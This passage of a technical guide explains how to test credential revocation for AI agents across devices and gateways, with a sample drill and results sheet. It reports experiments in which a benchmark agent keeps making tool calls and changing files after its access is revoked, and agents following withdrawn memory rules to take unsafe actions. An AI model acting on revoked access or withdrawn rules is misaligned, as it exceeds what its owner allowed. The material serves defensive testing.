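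2. **Fault.** A firewall rule on receiver B blocked its messages to the gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the gateways could still reach the file and database services.
3. **Recovery.** The researchers removed the rule, waited for the missing receipts and tried the calls again with new file and row names.

Half the blocks began with the fault and half with normal delivery. The researchers counted effects by inspecting the files and database rows directly rather than relying on the gateways' replies.

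| Phase | Receiver B | Calls that took effect in each block |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Stored the event, and its four gateways issued receipts | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | Stored the event, but its gateways issued no receipts | 112 of 225 |
| Recovery | Its four gateways issued receipts | 0 of 225 |

In every block with the fault, Keycloak received a success reply from receiver B, although four gateways were still accepting revoked calls. A second set of 16 machines gave the same counts. The clean recovery also shows that blocking receiver B's messages caused the effects.

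The 112 calls are 49.78% of the total, but this percentage doesn't predict how many revoked calls would succeed in practice. The layout fixed it in advance, because all of receiver B's gateways missed the event and they handled 112 calls. If the fault had cut off only one of those gateways, 28 calls would have succeeded, or 12.4%. The experiment measures what happens when this link fails but doesn't estimate how often it fails.

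In a related test, the researchers showed that a receiver can also fetch events from Keycloak. But Keycloak stops offering an event once a receiver has acknowledged it, so fetching cannot repair this fault. A builder could keep each event pending until the gateways' receipts arrive, or let gateways read missed events from a separate log.

### The same fault with a live agent

The 225 calls were a fixed list, whereas an agent chooses its next call after seeing the result of the last one. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an agent from MCPMark, a set of benchmark tasks for agents that use tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly small model, and worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The researchers revoked the agent's access after its first tool call finished but before it received the result.

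| | Normal delivery | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made further calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Further calls | 31, all denied | 344, all admitted |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145, in 16 runs |

The agent made far fewer calls under normal delivery because it usually gave up after a few refusals, so the ratio between the two totals would not apply to other tasks. The agent also did the work badly, and only four of the 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, passed the benchmark's own check. The result is good evidence that a working agent can cause real changes through a gateway that missed the revocation, but it does not show how much a more capable agent would do.

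In five of the 40 runs, the agent made no call after the revocation, so those runs did not test whether a gateway would refuse one. To avoid this, a drill should send fixed requests from a script instead of asking the laptop's agent to make calls.

### Two predictions that failed

Before running the studies, Liu and colleagues set targets for two further ideas, and both missed them.

One proposed repair route lets gateways that miss an event get it from other gateways or from a log. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, the researchers blocked direct delivery to some of them and measured the average number of revoked calls accepted per gateway. They set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway.

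| Gateways without direct delivery | Method | Revoked calls accepted per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Delivery plus repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Checking a log every ten seconds | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Delivery plus repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Checking a log every ten seconds | 50.5 | 6.0 |

At 50%, repair failed the test because it exceeded the limit, but it still accepted only about one-thirtieth as many revoked calls as log checking. One or two extra messages per gateway are negligible for a household, so this failure matters mainly to operators with very many gateways.

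The other idea was to schedule protection according to estimated risk. The researchers expected this to reduce two measures of harm by at least 30% compared with a uniform schedule. On recorded agent tasks, the estimates for both measures were slightly worse than under the uniform schedule, but the margins of error were wide, so the risk-based schedule may still help or hurt somewhat. An owner with half a dozen verifiers doesn't need to rely on it, because they can test them all.

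### A drill for the stolen laptop

The owner has to run the drill before a theft, because afterwards only the thief can send requests with the laptop's key. The steps below apply the six stages to the five devices, with the revocation at 2 p.m. Nobody has tested this suggested procedure as a whole.

1. **List the verifiers.** The issuer's record shows where the laptop's credentials work. The owner adds any access that the issuer does not control, such as the SSH login on the home server. If a service has two gateways, both go on the list. Nobody may shorten the list once the drill has started.
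2. **Set a deadline for each verifier.** With the settings chosen earlier, mail and files should refuse the laptop within five minutes and the calendar within ten. The payment gateway should refuse it at once.
3. **Test all five devices before the revocation.** Otherwise, the owner might blame the revocation for a device that was already broken. The laptop also leaves a shared document open.
4. **Suspend the laptop for an hour.** Services refuse a suspended device just as they refuse a removed one, and the owner does not have to enrol the laptop again afterwards. The owner should use the tablet for this, because the phone could not suspend the laptop again for 24 hours if it had done so for the drill. At least one drill should use a full removal, to test the vote and the new enrolment.
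5. **Try the laptop at every verifier.** A script sends a harmless request to each one every 20 seconds, until five minutes after the last deadline.
6. **Check the services' own records** from another device, to see whether any of those requests took effect.
7. **Try the other four devices again**, using the same requests as before the revocation.

Step 3 includes an open document because a service may refuse new requests while still serving old sessions. Microsoft warns that someone co-editing a document may keep access until they close the document or the program.

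#### Deadlines at outside providers

For a service that the owner does not run, the owner has to get the deadline from the provider's documentation or from measurements. The deadline also depends on how the owner revokes access. At Microsoft, a change to an access policy or group membership can take up to a day to take effect, far longer than a revocation event. Removing the laptop's account from a group is therefore a poor way to cut off the laptop quickly.

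The delay before a revocation takes effect can depend as much on the type of credential as on the provider. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, the original account of Aikido's measurements, Leon (2026) reports delays of about one minute for a newer kind of Gemini key and five seconds for the keys of service accounts, which programs use to log in. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for ordinary Google API keys. Google reopened Aikido's report as a top-priority bug on May 22, 2026, so the owner should measure the delay again before relying on the old figure.

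#### Choosing the request

A test request must require the permission that the owner is withdrawing. Amazon's cloud service has a request that returns the identity behind a credential, but according to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, it requires no permission and works even if an administrator has explicitly denied it. If the owner had blocked the laptop with an explicit denial, this request would still succeed, and the owner might wrongly conclude that the block had failed. It would also succeed on a device that had wrongly lost all its permissions.

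The test request should leave a trace that is easy to find and remove. The laptop can try to save a draft email, create an empty file, add an entry to a test calendar and pay one cent to the owner's other account. The owner then looks for the draft itself, because the mail service may have saved it even if the laptop shows an error message.

A single refusal is weak evidence of revocation when a provider has many servers. Leon found that one minute after a Google key was deleted, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. At 5%, a single request has a 95% chance of being refused even though the key still works. If each request reaches a random server, the owner would need to send 59 requests for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Location also affected the median success rate over the whole delay before deletion took effect, which was about 49% for machines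 in the eastern United States and western Europe but 22% for one in south-east Asia. A test from the owner's home might therefore give a different result from a thief's attempts elsewhere.

#### Waiting for the records

Logs also arrive late. Google gives administrators mail and file logs within a couple of minutes, but calendar logs and records of token use can take up to about two hours, and in rare cases an event never appears. An owner who checks the calendar log at 2:20 p.m. and finds no request from the laptop has learned very little. It helps to look for a request that certainly succeeded, such as one the phone made just after the laptop's last attempt. Until that request appears, the log is too incomplete to use.

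### A sample results sheet

In this example, the calendar has two gateways, one in a data centre and one at home, and the cloud machine has its own grant from the issuer. The owner suspends the laptop at 2:00:00 p.m.

| Verifier | Deadline | First refusal of the laptop | Effects after the deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 2:05 | 2:00:20 | None | Pass |
| Files, new requests | 2:05 | 2:04:40 | None | Pass |
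| Files, document left open | 2:05 | 2:04:40 | None | Pass |
| Calendar, data centre | 2:10 | 2:07:00 | None | Pass |
| Calendar, home | 2:10 | None by 2:15 | 15 test entries | **Fail** |
| Payments | 2:00 | 2:00:00 | None | Pass |

| Other device | Test request | At 1:55 | At 2:15 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Save a draft, and add a calendar entry through the data centre | Worked | Worked | Pass |
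| Tablet | Read the calendar through the data centre | Worked | Refused as revoked | **Fail** |
| Home server | Back up an empty file | Worked | Worked | Pass |
| Cloud machine | Read a test receipt | Worked | Worked | Pass |

The home calendar gateway is using an outdated list of revoked credentials. It should fetch the issuer's list every ten minutes, but the download has been failing for hours, and the gateway's copy dates from 9:40 that morning. The laptop would still lose access by 3 p.m. because its token lasts only one hour. In the theft, the same fault would have kept the calendar open to the thief until 11:21 instead of 10:31, an exposure window of 81 minutes instead of 31. The owner should repair the download and set the gateway to reject any list more than, say, 20 minutes old.

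The tablet has the opposite problem. The phone still works at the same gateway, so the gateway has not blocked the owner's whole account. The owner compares the credentials and finds that the issuer gave the laptop and the tablet the same number on its list, so revoking one revokes both. The tablet needs a new credential with its own number. If the owner had tested the tablet at the home gateway, the old list there would have let it in, and the owner would not have discovered the shared number.

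#### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The drill passes only if all of these hold:

- Every verifier on the original list refused every request from the laptop after its deadline.
- The services' records contain no effect of a request that the laptop made after the deadline.
- Each of the other four devices can still do what it could do before the revocation.

The drill fails if even one request from the revoked device is accepted after the revocation, or if any other device is wrongly blocked. It is inconclusive if a verifier was unreachable, a log has not arrived, or a test request was already failing before the revocation.

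The sample drill fails on two counts. Even if the home gateway starts refusing the laptop at 2:40, the result doesn't change, because the 15 entries show the revocation missed its deadline. Liu and colleagues apply the same rule, that a late receipt cannot cancel a violation, in a program that collects the evidence and gives the verdict. After the repairs, the owner should run the whole drill again with new names for the drafts and entries, so that nobody mistakes traces of the first drill for results of the second.

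Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a checker stops at an earlier stage. The revocation was complete in only one of their eight cases. A rule that accepted C3 as completion wrongly passed all seven incomplete cases, a rule that accepted C4 wrongly passed five, and the full check wrongly passed none. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and made this comparison afterwards, so it illustrates the kinds of mistake but does not measure how common they are.

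#### Checking between drills

For a smaller, more frequent test, the owner can enrol an imaginary sixth device, revoke it permanently, and try its credential at every gateway after each software update. Web security has a precedent in an industry rule, quoted in Let's Encrypt's *test-certs-site*, that requires certificate authorities to host test pages with valid, revoked and expired certificates so that software makers can see how their programs respond to each.

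One way to test a gateway is to present a credential that was issued to an imaginary device and then revoked. A gateway that accepts it has stopped checking for revocation. The credential must have a distant expiry date, or the gateway may refuse it only because it has expired, and it should give access only to a test folder. A refusal does not show that the gateway has the latest revocations, since it may have learned months ago that this credential was revoked.

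### What a passed drill cannot show

A pass covers only the verifiers on the list and the period of the test. If the owner forgot that the laptop could also log in to an old photo service, the drill cannot reveal it. A few drills also cannot rule out an occasional fault. A gateway that misses one revocation in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten monthly drills in a row. The owner can learn more by deliberately blocking one gateway's updates, as in the 16-machine experiment, which should make the drill fail.

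The laptop in a drill is also not under a thief's control. A thief could have copied the backup password and used it from another machine, so the owner still has to replace shared secrets ("Replacing shared secrets and readmitting a device"). The drill also sends only new requests. Revoking a credential does not cancel a request that the agent has already submitted (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026), so the owner needs separate evidence about those requests, such as quiescence reports ("Stopping work the device has already started").

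The other devices' agents may also keep following rules that the owner has withdrawn. For example, the owner may have replaced the rule "pay any invoice that the laptop has checked" in the agents' shared memory with "ask me about every invoice". Many memory systems keep the old rule and mark it as no longer valid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether such marks have any effect in five memory systems. They stored an old policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the retrieved results to agents running on nine models.

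None of the five systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both the old and new policies, and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. The agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. In such a case, the phone's agent would pass every service check because it has a valid credential and permission to pay.

Shen and colleagues built a filter that sits between the agent and its memory and holds back withdrawn entries. It works if the memory system exposes the mark, or if the old and new entries clearly contradict each other. An owner can add a simple check to the drill by storing a harmless rule, replacing it, and looking at what the memory returns when the phone's agent asks about it. The returned entries are better evidence than the agent's answer, since an agent that receives both rules may choose correctly in the drill but follow the old rule later.
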